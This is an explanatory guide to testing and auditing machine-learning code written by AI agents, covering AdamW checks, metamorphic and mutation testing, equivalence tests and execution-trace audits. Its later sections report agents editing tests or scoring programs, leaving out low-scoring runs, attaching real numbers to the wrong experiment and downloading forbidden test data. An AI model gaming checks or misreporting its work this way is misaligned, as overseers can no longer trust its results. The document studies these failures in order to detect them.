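Agreement with a reference shows only that the new program does what the reference does. If the reference contains a mistake, a correct program will fail the comparison and one that copies the mistake will pass. The released code for LayerNorm Scaling, for example, never applied the method, so it would have been a bad reference. Two correct programs can also differ because they follow different conventions. PyTorch's AdamW ties weight decay to the learning rate, but the version in MosaicML's *composer.optim.decoupled_weight_decay* doesn't. A tester has to know which version the specification calls for.

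### Checking one optimizer step by hand

A single step is enough to distinguish AdamW from Adam with an L2 penalty. On the first step, Adam's corrected averages are the gradient and its square. Ignoring the small constant $\epsilon$, the ratio $\hat m_1/\sqrt{\hat v_1}$ is therefore 1 for a positive gradient and −1 for a negative one, so Adam's update moves the weight by exactly the learning rate, however large the gradient is.

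Take a weight of 1, a gradient of 0.1, a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.1. Like PyTorch, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) multiplies AdamW's decay by the learning rate. With that convention, AdamW gives

$$1 - 0.1 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 1 = 0.89.$$

Adam with L2 adds the decay term to the gradient, which becomes $0.1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.2$. Dividing this by its own size gives 1, so the new weight is

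$$1 - 0.1 \times \frac{0.2}{0.2} = 0.90.$$

The next table repeats the calculation for two other gradients. It also includes the rule as Loshchilov and Hutter published it, which doesn't multiply the decay by the learning rate.

| Gradient | AdamW, decay times learning rate | AdamW as published | Adam with L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| −0.05 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

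A zero gradient clearly separates the common library version of AdamW from Adam with L2, but it can't separate the published version from Adam with L2 because the learning rate and the decay are equal in this example. The small negative gradient is the best of the three inputs because AdamW follows the gradient and increases the weight before applying the decay, while in Adam with L2 the penalty outweighs the gradient and reverses the step.

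Some tests can't distinguish separate weight decay from an L2 penalty. Suppose a tester checks the weight decay code with plain gradient descent, before adding Adam's averages, because the arithmetic is easier. With the original gradient of 0.1, separate decay gives $1 - 0.1 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 1 = 0.98$ and an L2 penalty gives $1 - 0.1 \times (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.98$, so both programs pass.

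A one-step test also can't check the constants in Adam's moving averages, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, because the bias correction cancels them on the first step. The test needs at least one more step with a different gradient.

### How close is close enough?

Computers round decimal numbers, so correct programs can produce slightly different results. In double-precision arithmetic, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ and $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ differ in the sixteenth decimal place. Graphics cards often add numbers in a different order from ordinary processors, and small differences can grow over thousands of training steps. A test that requires exact equality will reject many correct programs.

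A loose tolerance is worse, because it can hide the error the test is meant to find. With a more typical learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01, one step from a weight of 1 with a positive gradient gives 0.99899 for AdamW and 0.99900 for Adam with L2, so a tolerance of 0.0001 would accept either. The easiest solution is to use unrealistically large settings, as in the worked example, so that the difference is far bigger than any rounding error.

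*Testing Scientific Software* (Kanewala and Bieman, 2018) reviewed 62 studies and found that choosing a tolerance was a common difficulty. One of these studies showed that tightening the tolerance caught more faults. Another, on climate software, reduced the build-up of rounding errors by splitting an algorithm into small steps and testing each one separately. To choose a tolerance, a tester can run the reference in both single and double precision, measure the difference between the results, and set the tolerance slightly above it.

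### Cases with known answers

Without a reference implementation, a tester can still use cases simple enough to solve by hand. Limiting cases are especially convenient, because setting some quantity to zero or to an extreme often makes the answer obvious:

- With a learning rate of zero, training shouldn't change any weights.
- A classifier that gives ten classes equal probability should have a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$.
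- If someone shuffles all the labels at random, test accuracy should fall to chance. If it doesn't, the program is probably leaking test answers into training.
- In a simulation of drag, an object with a drag coefficient of zero and no other force on it should keep a constant speed.

Numerical simulations have another useful check. Many methods for solving equations come with a proven rate at which the error shrinks as the steps get smaller. If $e_h$ is the error with step size $h$, the observed order of the method is

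$$p = \log_2\frac{e_h}{e_{h/2}}.$$

For a second-order method, halving the step should cut an error of 0.08 to about 0.02. If the error only falls to 0.04, the program is behaving like a first-order method, even though its output may look reasonable on a plot.

Checks of this kind seem to work well on AI-written code. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) reports that an agent applying classical numerical checks reduced silent failures from 42 percent to 1.5 percent over 134 test cases. Yang works for a company in this area. Mathematicians had also already worked out what to check for these problems, whereas a new machine learning method rarely comes with a proven error rate.

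Kanewala and Bieman warn that simple cases may miss rounding and overflow problems and don't represent how people actually use the code. A limiting case may even be the only one where the right and wrong methods agree, as AdamW and Adam with L2 regularization do when weight decay is zero.

### Metamorphic testing

Often nobody knows the correct output, but it's still clear how the output should respond to a change in the input. *Metamorphic testing* checks such relations. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced the idea in *Metamorphic Testing*, using the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. Checking that a path is the shortest can be very hard. But if every link works equally well in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the program gives two different distances, it has a bug.

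Chen and colleagues also used successful tests to create new ones. For example, a program might search the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 by repeatedly halving it. A bug makes the program skip one element whenever it moves to the right half, but it still finds 25 in the correct position, 6. The tester then searches for the neighbours of 25, which are 18 and 40 and must be in positions 5 and 7. The program reports that neither is in the list.

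AdamW has its own metamorphic relation. Multiplying the loss by ten should leave the new weights the same, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$. Every gradient becomes ten times larger, but Adam divides the gradient by its typical size, so the factor cancels, and AdamW's decay doesn't depend on the gradient. In Adam with L2, the penalty becomes smaller relative to the gradient, so the result can change. With the gradient of −0.05 from the table, AdamW gives 1.09 before and after the change, while Adam with L2 goes from 0.90 to 1.10, so a tester can detect the error without knowing the correct value.

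With a gradient of 0.1, this test would miss the error because Adam with L2 gives 0.90 both times. It makes sense to try many gradients, which *property-based testing* automates. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) explains that a property is a condition that must hold and a generator supplies the cases. Here the property is that multiplying the loss doesn't change the update, and the generator would produce random weights, gradients and settings. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that one relation can serve as the test oracle for any number of generated cases.

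Satisfying a relation doesn't prove that a program is correct. A program that omitted weight decay would also pass the tenfold-loss test. People also have to think of the relations, and Kanewala and Bieman note that they can miss important ones. Language models can help, but their tests need checking too, because when one fails, the fault may be in the test. In *LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent* (2025), four models wrote test cases from given relations, and even the best model's tests were correct only 85 percent of the time on one benchmark and 93 percent on another.

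### AI-written simulators that only reproduce the past

The strongest evidence for targeted tests comes from AI-written simulators. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz et al., 2026) studies programs that simulate processes such as loan applications to answer "what if" questions. The usual check is to run a program on past inputs and compare its results with recorded outcomes withheld from the AI agent that wrote it.

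In one set of loan records, every applicant took exactly one day to fill in a form. One program read each applicant's time from the records but always used one day regardless. It reproduced every recorded outcome and got a perfect score. When it was run on a hypothetical applicant who finished in one second, its answer was a full day late.

Abdul-Muumin and colleagues built Vouch, a system that tests the kind of change each question asks about. For a question about one applicant's time, it adds an hour to a different applicant's form and checks that the program's output changes, but that nothing changes before that moment. The table shows results for 62 programs written by two Claude models. The baseline accepts any answer from a program that passed its platform's own checks.

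| Check | Questions answered | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90.0% | 277 |
| Must reproduce the recorded history | 85.1% | 207 |
| The same, plus randomly chosen tests | 84.9% | 205 |
| Vouch | 80.1% | 5 |

Random tests made almost no difference, because most of the errors (195 of the 277 wrong answers) were on questions that changed the probability of a case taking one route rather than another. These probabilities never varied in the records, so a program could ignore them and still match the records. In one example, six programs all predicted that a case would finish after 47,253 seconds, when the right answer was 207,014.

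The extra safety has a drawback, since Vouch also rejected 430 of 6,075 correct answers. The benefit depends heavily on how agents write the programs. Of the 207 wrong answers that survived the history check, 202 came from one program-writing platform, while sixteen programs written by an ordinary coding agent gave no wrong answers. The tests covered the same kinds of change as the questions, so the study doesn't show how well Vouch would handle changes of a kind nobody had planned for.

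A language model that can run code may still judge it only by reading it. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues let Claude Haiku run each program before judging its answers, but it did so in only 41.8 percent of cases and judged the rest by reading. A team that wants the code tested should specify which tests to run and require their outputs.

### Would the tests notice a mistake?

A program can pass a hundred tests because it is correct or because the tests are weak. *Mutation testing* helps distinguish these cases. The tester makes many copies of the program, puts one small error in each, and counts how many of these "mutants" fail at least one test. To check whether the tests would catch mechanism drift, the tester should use errors that resemble the drift an agent might introduce, such as omitting a component or using the wrong optimizer.

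Here are five such errors in AdamW, tested with the same weight and settings as before and a tolerance of 0.001. The two-step test uses a gradient of 0.1 and then 0.3, and should give 0.7893.

| Planted error | One step, gradient 0.1 | Two steps | Tenfold loss, gradient −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty instead of weight decay | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Decay not multiplied by the learning rate | Caught | Caught | Missed |
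| No decay | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| $\beta_1$ of 0.8 instead of 0.9 | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| $\beta_2$ of 0.99 instead of 0.999 | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The last error changes the two-step result by less than 0.0002. A tolerance of 0.0001 would catch it, but the tester might not have known to set one that tight without planting the error.

Offutt and Untch, in *Mutation 2000*, describe mutation testing as powerful but computationally intensive. This isn't a problem for a single component such as an optimizer, where a test takes a fraction of a second, but retraining a large model for every mutant would usually take too much computation. Some mutants also behave exactly like the original code. No correct test can detect these, and a person may have to identify them.

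In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, Li and Hai (2026) used 6,947 mutants to measure how well metamorphic tests work on a common kind of AI-written program. These programs translate a word problem, such as how to make the most profit with 200 hours of labour, into equations for a solver. The tests check relations that must hold for any correct translation. For instance, allowing more hours can't reduce the best possible profit.

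Of the mutants with types of error that the tests could in principle detect, 23.8 percent still gave the right answer to the original problem, so a check of the final number would pass them all. The metamorphic tests caught 40.4 percent of these mutants and raised no false alarms on 326 correct programs. An older method, which expects the answer to move by at least 5 percent after an extreme change to an input, wrongly flagged 54.9 percent of the correct programs. Its assumption is often false, because changing the supply of something makes no difference if there was already plenty of it.

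The tests were much weaker without an independent specification. Given a declared list of constraints, they caught 42.9 percent of mutants with a missing constraint. When the list came from the program itself, they caught none, because a constraint missing from the program was also missing from the list. An agent that writes tests by looking at its own code will have the same problem.

A language model that only read the problem and the program caught more errors than the metamorphic tests did. On a smaller set of 132 mutants and 60 correct programs, DeepSeek-V4-flash, voting over five attempts, flagged 93.2 percent of the mutants and 11.7 percent of the correct programs. The metamorphic tests flagged 47.7 percent of the mutants and none of the correct programs. Both are worth using, because a failed test proves that something is wrong, while a flag from the model only suggests it. These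 were short word problems, and a model may do much worse on a large repository.

### When training is random

Training usually involves random starting weights and a random order of examples, both set by a number called the seed. Two runs of the same program with different seeds will give different accuracies, so comparing two programs on a single run of each isn't fair. The size of this variation depends on the task and the metric. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites earlier work in which a standard image classifier's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points over 50 seeds. Its own experiments measured how often a model's predictions are provably safe from small changes to the input, and found a standard deviation of 28.8 points over ten seeds.

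Researchers often report only the uncertainty from having a limited number of test questions. If a model answers a share $p$ of $m$ questions correctly, the variance from this source is about $p(1-p)/m$. It doesn't include variation between training runs, which was about twice as large in the experiments in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026).

An *equivalence test* checks whether two programs perform alike, starting from the assumption that they don't. A common mistake is to infer equal performance from the lack of a significant difference in an ordinary test. With few runs, even a large difference may not be significant. For an equivalence test, the team chooses a margin before seeing the results, which is the largest difference it is willing to ignore. It then calculates a 90 percent confidence interval for the true difference and accepts equivalence only if the whole interval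 is inside the margin. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, one for each end of the margin.

Suppose a team trains the new program and the reference with five seeds each. Both have a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, and their average accuracies differ by 0.2. For $n$ runs of each program, the interval is

$$\bar d \pm t\,s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 0.2 \pm 1.86 \times 0.4 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{5}} \approx 0.2 \pm 0.47,$$

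where $\bar d$ is the average difference, $s$ is the standard deviation, and $t = 1.86$ comes from the t-distribution with eight degrees of freedom. The interval runs from about −0.27 to 0.67. With a margin of 1.0, the programs are equivalent in accuracy. With a margin of 0.5, the result is inconclusive. If the team had used 20 seeds each and found the same average and spread, the interval would have been about −0.01 to 0.41, narrow enough for the smaller margin.

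Very similar averages can still leave a lot of doubt about whether two versions of a program perform equally well. In *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026), two versions of an image recognition system had average accuracies of 85.167 and 85.133 percent over three seeds. The difference was only 0.033 points, but its 95 percent interval ran from −1.786 to 1.719. Even a 90 percent interval would be about 1.2 points on either side, too wide to show equivalence within a margin of 1.0 point. The paper correctly says that the results don't establish equivalent performance.

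Passing an equivalence test doesn't show that two programs use the same mechanism. If AdamW improved accuracy by 0.6 points, a program that used the wrong optimizer could still pass with a margin of 1.0 points, given enough seeds. A narrower margin helps only if the mechanism affects accuracy on the task.

### Removing a component

An ablation is another way to test a mechanism. If the paper reports that removing a component lowers accuracy by 2 points, but removing it from the new program lowers accuracy by only 0.1, the component has very little effect there. With five seeds and a standard deviation of 0.4 points, as before, the 90 percent interval for the drop would run from about −0.37 to 0.57, well below 2.

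A small loss has several possible causes. The program may never call the component, or may call it with the wrong settings. The component may be correct but need a larger model or more data before it helps, or the paper may have overstated its effect. Before starting more training runs, a tester should give both versions the same weights and input and check whether their outputs differ. Identical outputs would show that the switch doesn't work or that the component isn't active for that input. This check would have exposed the error in the RECLAIM run in which the program read "False" as true.

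A drop in score of the expected size is good evidence that the component matters, but it doesn't show that it's the right one. Removing an L2 penalty might also lower the score by 2 points if the model needed some way to keep its weights small. To test for AdamW specifically, the team should compare AdamW with the L2 version as well as with no decay. It should also tune the settings separately for each version, since settings chosen for one may make another look worse than it is.

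### Visible and hidden tests

An agent that can see the tests may try to pass them instead of implementing the method. *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (2025) warns that models often change tests to make them pass without solving the problem. The simplest protection is to keep the official copy of the tests where the agent can't edit it.

Agents may also stop too early. In *MirrorCode* (2026), agents had to rebuild programs from the programs' behaviour alone, and they tended to submit their work once the visible tests passed. Passing tests are often the only sign an agent has that it is finished, but the visible tests may cover only a small part of what the program should do.

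Hidden tests can catch a program that stores the answers to the visible tests or handles only those examples. This stops working if the agent can keep resubmitting and see which hidden tests failed, because it can then adjust its code to pass them. Hidden tests also need to change something that was constant in all the examples the agent saw, not just the specific numbers. The loan simulator passed a hidden test because the hidden outcomes came from the same kind of records as the visible ones, in which every applicant took one day.

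For a machine learning method, hidden tests could use a batch size, number of classes, or decay setting that does not appear in the paper. The specification should define what the program must do in these cases. Otherwise, a test may fail only because the agent made a different but reasonable choice.

### When two mechanisms agree on every test

If two mechanisms give the same output on every tested input, no analysis of those outputs can tell them apart. Li and Hai prove a version of this for their tests. A program with an extra constraint that doesn't affect any tested case gets the same results as a correct program, but it could still give a wrong answer on an untested case. In their experiments, the tests caught none of the 326 mutants of this kind.

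Some undetectable differences are harmless. Li and Hai's tests also missed every mutant that doubled the quantity to be maximized or minimized, but doubling every plan's profit doesn't change which plan is best. Other differences matter even when the outputs are the same, because the specification requires a particular way of producing them. A privacy method, for example, might require adding random noise before storing any data. A program that stores the original data and adds noise later could publish identical results without protecting anyone.

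Comparing intermediate quantities helps because it lets a tester observe more of the mechanism, but it can't cover code that behaves differently outside the tests. In Fei and colleagues' quantum task, a tester who set the right environment variable would have seen the real search work. The tester would still need to know how the program ran when it produced the submitted result to tell whether that result came from the search or the stored answer.

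## Auditing the record of what the agent ran

An *execution trace* is the record of an agent's commands, code versions, logs, outputs and errors. In the quantum task, a trace would show whether anyone had set the environment variable. An auditor uses the trace to try to establish a number's *provenance*, the chain that links it to the run and the code that produced it.

### What the record should hold

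| Record | What to save | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Each command with its arguments, environment variables and time | Which program ran, and with which options |
| Code version | The exact version behind each run, including unsaved edits | Whether the code under review is the code that ran |
| Configuration | The final settings the program used | Whether an argument overrode the settings file |
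| Data | File names, row counts and a hash of each file | Whether the run used the full, specified dataset |
| Seeds | Every random seed | Whether someone else can repeat the run |
| Logs | All messages, warnings and errors | Whether training finished |
| Raw outputs | Individual predictions as well as their average | Whether the reported number follows from them |
| All runs | Failed, cancelled and repeated runs too | Whether the agent discarded results |

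A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, which changes if anyone alters the file.

An auditor needs the version of the code used in a particular run, because an agent often keeps editing after it gets its best result. In *From Trajectories to Evidence*, Zhuang, Lao and colleagues (2026) had an agent adapt methods from 30 papers to a recommendation system at the Chinese company Kuaishou. For 22 of the 30, the last valid round scored below an earlier one. In those cases, an auditor who opened only the final code would be reading a different program from the one that produced the best score.

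Few AI research systems publish this much. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a small sample of 24 systems and found that 83 percent released code but only 38 percent released seeds or execution traces. Missing files can also make an audit impossible. Shen and colleagues started with 188 agent-written repositories and could audit only 96. Of the other 92, 79 lacked a dataset or a saved model, ten lacked source code and three lacked a report.

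### Following a number back to its run

Suppose an agent reports that AdamW reaches 93.4 percent accuracy on 10,000 test images, averaged over five seeds, compared with 93.0 percent for Adam with an L2 penalty.

The auditor starts with the 93.4 in the report, finds the script that wrote it, and finds the five runs the script averaged. RECLAIM's auditor traces numbers back to commands in much the same way. If the agent typed the 93.4 in by hand, no script wrote it, and the auditor has to search the logs for runs that fit the description.

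Next, the auditor checks that the code version recorded for each run is the one the line-by-line reviewers approved. The saved settings should include AdamW and the specified decay, and the hashes should match those of the specified training and test files. The five runs should differ only in their seeds.

The auditor then recomputes the result by comparing each run's saved predictions with the correct labels. The accuracies are 93.1, 93.6, 93.2, 93.7 and 93.4 percent, which do average 93.4. It's best to write a short new script for this, because reusing the agent's evaluation function would repeat any error in it.

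Finally, the auditor looks for anything the report leaves out. The logs show eight AdamW runs, but the report includes only five. The other three finished normally, with accuracies of 92.3, 92.6 and 92.5 percent. Including them lowers the average to 93.05 percent, and almost all of AdamW's advantage disappears. Leaving out a run that crashed before producing a score is usually harmless, but leaving out runs because they scored low makes the average misleadingly high. A study contract that listed five runs in advance would make the three extra ones easy to spot. The auditor should also compare the code between runs, in case the agent changed it after an early low score, for example by adding a filter on the test images.

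### Real numbers attached to the wrong experiment

A number can come from a real run and still not support the claim made from it. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied papers from a benchmark in which nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems and submitted their working files. The benchmark's AI judge had found mismatches between the code and the paper in 52 percent of its checks, and hard-coded values in only 1 percent. For instance, one paper claimed 400 passes through the training data, but the logs showed 320.

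The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results. Of these, 158 came from the result that the paper described and 53 did not. In 47 of the 53 cases, the number was in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The other six were missing from the files, and some of those were quoted from earlier papers. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 81 percent of unsupported numbers were real values reported for the wrong result.

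| What the paper reported | Where the number came from |
|---|---|
| Error of the proposed method, 0.045 | A standard deviation from a different test |
| Accuracy measure for the proposed method, 0.9992 | The baseline's result |
| Average error over three seeds | One seed's result |
| Cost multiplier, 1.57 | A line saying that a step took 1.57 seconds |
| Result for an encoder, 0.1000 | A configuration setting |

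Reporting a baseline's score under the new method's name is an especially serious mistake in a reproduction, because the score can look like a success even if the new method doesn't work.

Automatically searching the agent's files for a reported number can't catch misattribution, because a misattributed number is in the files by definition. Numbers also match by coincidence. If the files hold 5,000 values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a made-up number with three decimal places has about a 99 percent chance of matching at least one of them. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' samples, this search accepted 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported numbers. It also accepted 88 percent of decoys made by slightly changing reported numbers.

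They therefore wrote a program that also compares descriptions. Let $C$ be the set of words around the number in the paper, and $E$ the words attached to a matching value in the files, such as its column heading and file name. The match scores

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}.$$

Shared words raise the score, and long, general descriptions lower it. The program accepts a number if its best match scores at least 0.12 and beats the best matches for ten decoys. One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749, and a results file held the value 0.87487 under the name `half_chain_entropy_bits`. The program accepted this match, which scored 0.38. The encoder result of 0.1000 appeared 24 times in the files, but its best match was the configuration setting, which scored 0.11, below the threshold.

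The researchers compared the program with Claude Opus 5.5, which received the passage from the paper and the three best-matching entries. The table covers 129 results they had not used for tuning.

| Method | Supported numbers accepted, out of 94 | Unsupported numbers accepted, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere in the files | 94 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 | 11 |
| Matching program | 51 | 6 |
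| Both the program and Claude accept | 51 | 1 |

A sensible procedure is to accept a number when both methods accept it and have a person check the rest. Rejection by the program is poor evidence that a number is wrong. In the part of the sample reserved for a final test, 19 of the 31 numbers the program didn't accept were properly supported. These results come from one benchmark, and two members of the research team labelled the numbers, so the 81 percent figure may not hold for other agents.

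### Finding one command among hundreds

Checking reported numbers won't reveal everything an agent did to get them, so a person or a program also has to read the whole trace. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, which tests whether language models can find the exact commands an agent used to cheat on a machine learning research task. In one example, the agent edited the scoring program to keep only the best seed's score instead of the average. In another, it returned meaningless text during a speed test.

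All 169 traces in HackBench contain cheating. In 41, the agent cheated of its own accord. For the other 128, a language model inserted cheating commands into real traces and adjusted later outputs to fit. The median trace is over a million characters long and has 264 commands, only one of which is cheating.

In the next table, precision is the share of flagged commands that were cheating, and recall is the share of cheating commands that the model flagged. Li and colleagues calculated both measures for every trace, then averaged each one across traces.

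| Model reading the trace | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% | 64.9% |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% | 53.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 56.6% | 54.1% | 52.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.7% | 54.6% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2% | 57.9% | 50.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 44.7% | 38.4% | 39.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 33.0% | 32.3% |

If a trace has one cheating command, a model that flags it and one innocent command gets an F1 of 67 percent. The best models can therefore help a person decide where to look, but a trace with no flags could still contain cheating. Stronger models now exist and may do better.

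HackBench can't be used to measure how often these models would flag an honest agent as cheating, because it has no honest traces. Some of its natural cases may also be easier than average, because GPT-5.6 Sol picked the candidates for human auditors to check, and any cheating it missed never entered the benchmark.

### Searching for a wider range of violations

Most departures from a specification aren't cheating, so an audit should also look for broken constraints and inaccurate descriptions. Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *RIDAR*, defined 14 types of research integrity violation. Four concern novelty claims and citations. The other ten concern the experiments and the final report:

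| Violation | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Breaks an explicit rule about data, tools, time or method |
| Result fabrication | Reports a result or log that no run produced |
| Selective reporting | Leaves out unfavourable results |
| Experiment design gaming | Designs a test that favours one conclusion from the start |
| Outcome-dependent design change | Changes the design after seeing results, to favour the outcome |
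| Test-case exploitation | Uses test data to develop the method |
| Evaluator gaming | Exploits the way a scoring program works |
| Evaluator tampering | Changes the scoring program without disclosing it |
| Scientific reporting manipulation | Describes real work in a way the records contradict |
| Contribution inflation | Overstates what the results show |

By these definitions, using Adam with an L2 penalty is a constraint violation if the task required AdamW. If the report also says that the agent used AdamW, that is scientific reporting manipulation.

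The RIDAR system uses two language models. GLM-5.3 reads the trace in segments and keeps a notebook of the task's goals, constraints and results. It answers a fixed list of questions, such as whether each reported number has the right metric, data split and run. GPT-5.6 Sol then checks each suspected violation against the cited lines and searches the trace for others. A separate rule-based program makes sure every segment is read.

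RIDAR had an F1 of 85.2 percent on 60 traces that 17 experts had annotated. Without the violations that the second search added, recall would have dropped from 83.3 to 38.9 percent, while precision would have risen only from 87.1 to 93.2 percent. This is good evidence that a single pass through a long trace misses many violations.

Siow and colleagues then applied RIDAR to 300 runs by six combinations of model and agent software. It flagged 3,964 violations, with at least one in 299 of the runs. Inaccurate descriptions and overstatements made up 57.6 percent of them. One agent repeated its selection of image classifiers on 40 random resamples of its data to test how consistently it would choose the same ones. The agent reported that the core models appeared in over 90 percent of the resamples. One appeared in 38, but two others appeared in only 25 and 22, and the agent had added a fourth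 model after the test.

The figure of 299 out of 300 is not comparable with Gray Swan's cheating rates, because a single overstated sentence or wrong citation counts as a violation. The researchers also deliberately left time limits unenforced and test answers within the agents' reach, to see whether agents broke the rules. On the tasks taken from machine learning competitions, 88 percent of runs involved test-case exploitation or evaluator gaming.

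#### Intervening during the run

RIDAR can also send feedback while the agent is still working. When the agent tries to finish, the system keeps the session open, reviews the remaining steps and prompts the agent for corrections. Siow and colleagues repeated 60 of the runs with this feedback, and the average number of violations left at the end fell from 14.9 to 9.4.

The largest reductions were in citation errors and inaccurate reporting. An agent can often fix these by rewriting text, which makes the report more accurate but doesn't make the code follow the specification. In eight of the 60 pairs, the run with feedback ended with more violations than the original, mainly because the live system, which uses only GLM-5.3, had failed to detect them. GLM-5.3 also did the first reading for the final count, so both averages could omit violations that it tends to miss.

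### Records that are easier to audit

The layout of a trace also affects how much an auditor finds. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that divides its work into rounds, each testing one hypothesis, and each round into separate requests. After every request, the system saves the agents' conversations, settings and intermediate results. It also saves versions of the code, data and figures, labelled with the round and request, so an auditor can see what information and files the agents had at any point.

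To test whether this helps, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's report on classifying variable stars and 50 from each of two other systems' reports. The other systems were Kosmos, another AI research system, which left separate notebooks and transcripts, and a coding agent that left one large, unstructured folder. They altered 25 of each system's claims to make the results look better, using five different selections, and asked AI auditors to find the changes.

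With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, F1 was 0.965 for DiscoveryAgent's trace and lower for the traces from Kosmos and the coding agent. This gap was larger with weaker auditor models. When GPT-5.6 Sol saw only the reports, F1 was 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.67, so without a trace the auditor must have missed most of the altered claims.

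The layout of the record affects which errors auditors catch. One altered claim gave the share of stars with a certain measurement as 58.7 percent instead of 44.3. Only three of six audits of the Kosmos trace caught this, because the relevant summary only pointed to the file that held the true figure. In the coding agent's report, the researchers deleted a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed the deletion, because the evidence was scattered over several experiments.

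Audit agents also seem to help people. In an hour, four reviewers who could question an audit agent found an average of 3.5 planted errors in a paper about predicting the effects of protein mutations. Four reviewers with only the paper and code found an average of 0.25. The groups were small, and Queen and colleagues were testing their own system. In both experiments, they planted the errors in the written reports, so the results measure how well auditors can compare a report with its record, not how well they can spot a wrong method.

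An error found during the protein work is perhaps more convincing, because nobody had planted it. An audit agent found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data, despite instructions not to, and identified the round when it did so. The researchers restored the system to the end of the fifth round, tightened its access controls and continued from there. Without a saved copy of each stage, they might have had to discard the whole run.

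### Combining the record with a fresh run

A trace records what happened in an earlier run, while a fresh run shows what the code does now. Shen and colleagues' system, ReAgent, combines a static check of the code with a dynamic check that runs it.

In the static check, ReAgent records the method, dataset, settings and result for each claim in the report, then looks for the code that implements it. It checks for faults such as hard-coded results, missing or bypassed modules, algorithms that differ from the description, invented datasets and leaked test answers. In the dynamic check, one agent plans which claims to test and another runs the experiments. The second agent may repair file paths and software settings but not change the method. ReAgent saves the commands, configuration, dataset and logs with each claim, so a person can check its verdict later.

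The verdict on a claim can be matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced. A separate "blocked" verdict is useful because a missing package or dataset is not evidence that the claim is false.

ReAgent needs both checks because the static check can't show that the code produced the reported number, and the dynamic check can pass even if the code doesn't implement the intended method.

### Requiring evidence before the agent can finish

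Auditing is much easier if the agent has to save the evidence as it works. In the workflow that Hans and Bilionis designed, called Paper-replication, the agent first lists the claims it will reproduce, each of which becomes a target. For target $j$, it must assemble an evidence bundle

$$E_j = (\hat y_j, R_j, P_j, C_j, G_j).$$

Here $\hat y_j$ is the agent's result and $R_j$ is the record of the run that produced it. $P_j$ links the result to its code, settings and seed, and to the passages of the paper that justify the implementation. $C_j$ compares the result with the paper's, and $G_j$ records where the agent's result appears in its report.

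Checks outside the agent prevent it from marking a target as matched if any part of the bundle is missing. They also use hashes to detect figures copied from the paper, although Hans and Bilionis acknowledge that hashes can't rule out every altered copy. If data or details are unavailable, the target stays unmatched and the agent has to record why. These checks are a much better basis for deciding that the work is finished than the agent's closing message.

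The workflow's 158 matches over twelve runs are less impressive than they sound, because the agent chose both the targets and the rule for accepting each one. Repeated runs divided papers into different targets and used different types of acceptance rules, and some runs came closer to the published numbers than others, so a match in one run could mean much less than a match in another. The simplest remedy is for a person to set the targets and acceptance rules before the agent starts.

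### What even a complete record can't settle

Logs are much weaker evidence if the agent can edit them. RIDAR's definition of result fabrication includes logs that an agent wrote by hand and presented as the output of a run. The best protection is to have the software that runs the agent record commands and outputs as they happen, somewhere the agent can't change them. The software should also store file hashes there. A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the system recorded it, but not that its contents were accurate.

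The auditor shouldn't be able to change the record either. When one of DiscoveryAgent's audit agents needs to run code, it gets read-only access to the original files and saves its own work in a separate folder.

A complete and accurate trace can also record the wrong method. In a study of immune cells, DiscoveryAgent had to identify paralogs, which are genes that arose when an ancestral gene was duplicated. It instead grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so every gene whose name started with "CD" counted as related. A later audit of the trace caught the mistake, which undermined that round's conclusion. But a reader who didn't know what a paralog was could have confirmed that the code ran as recorded and missed the mistake.

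Zhuang, Lao and colleagues count an experiment as valid only if it passes four tests: the code makes the intended change, the run finishes, the comparison follows the protocol, and the original paper's defining mechanism is still present. A trace can show that the run finished and provide much of the evidence on whether the comparison followed the protocol. The other two tests depend on knowing what the method requires.

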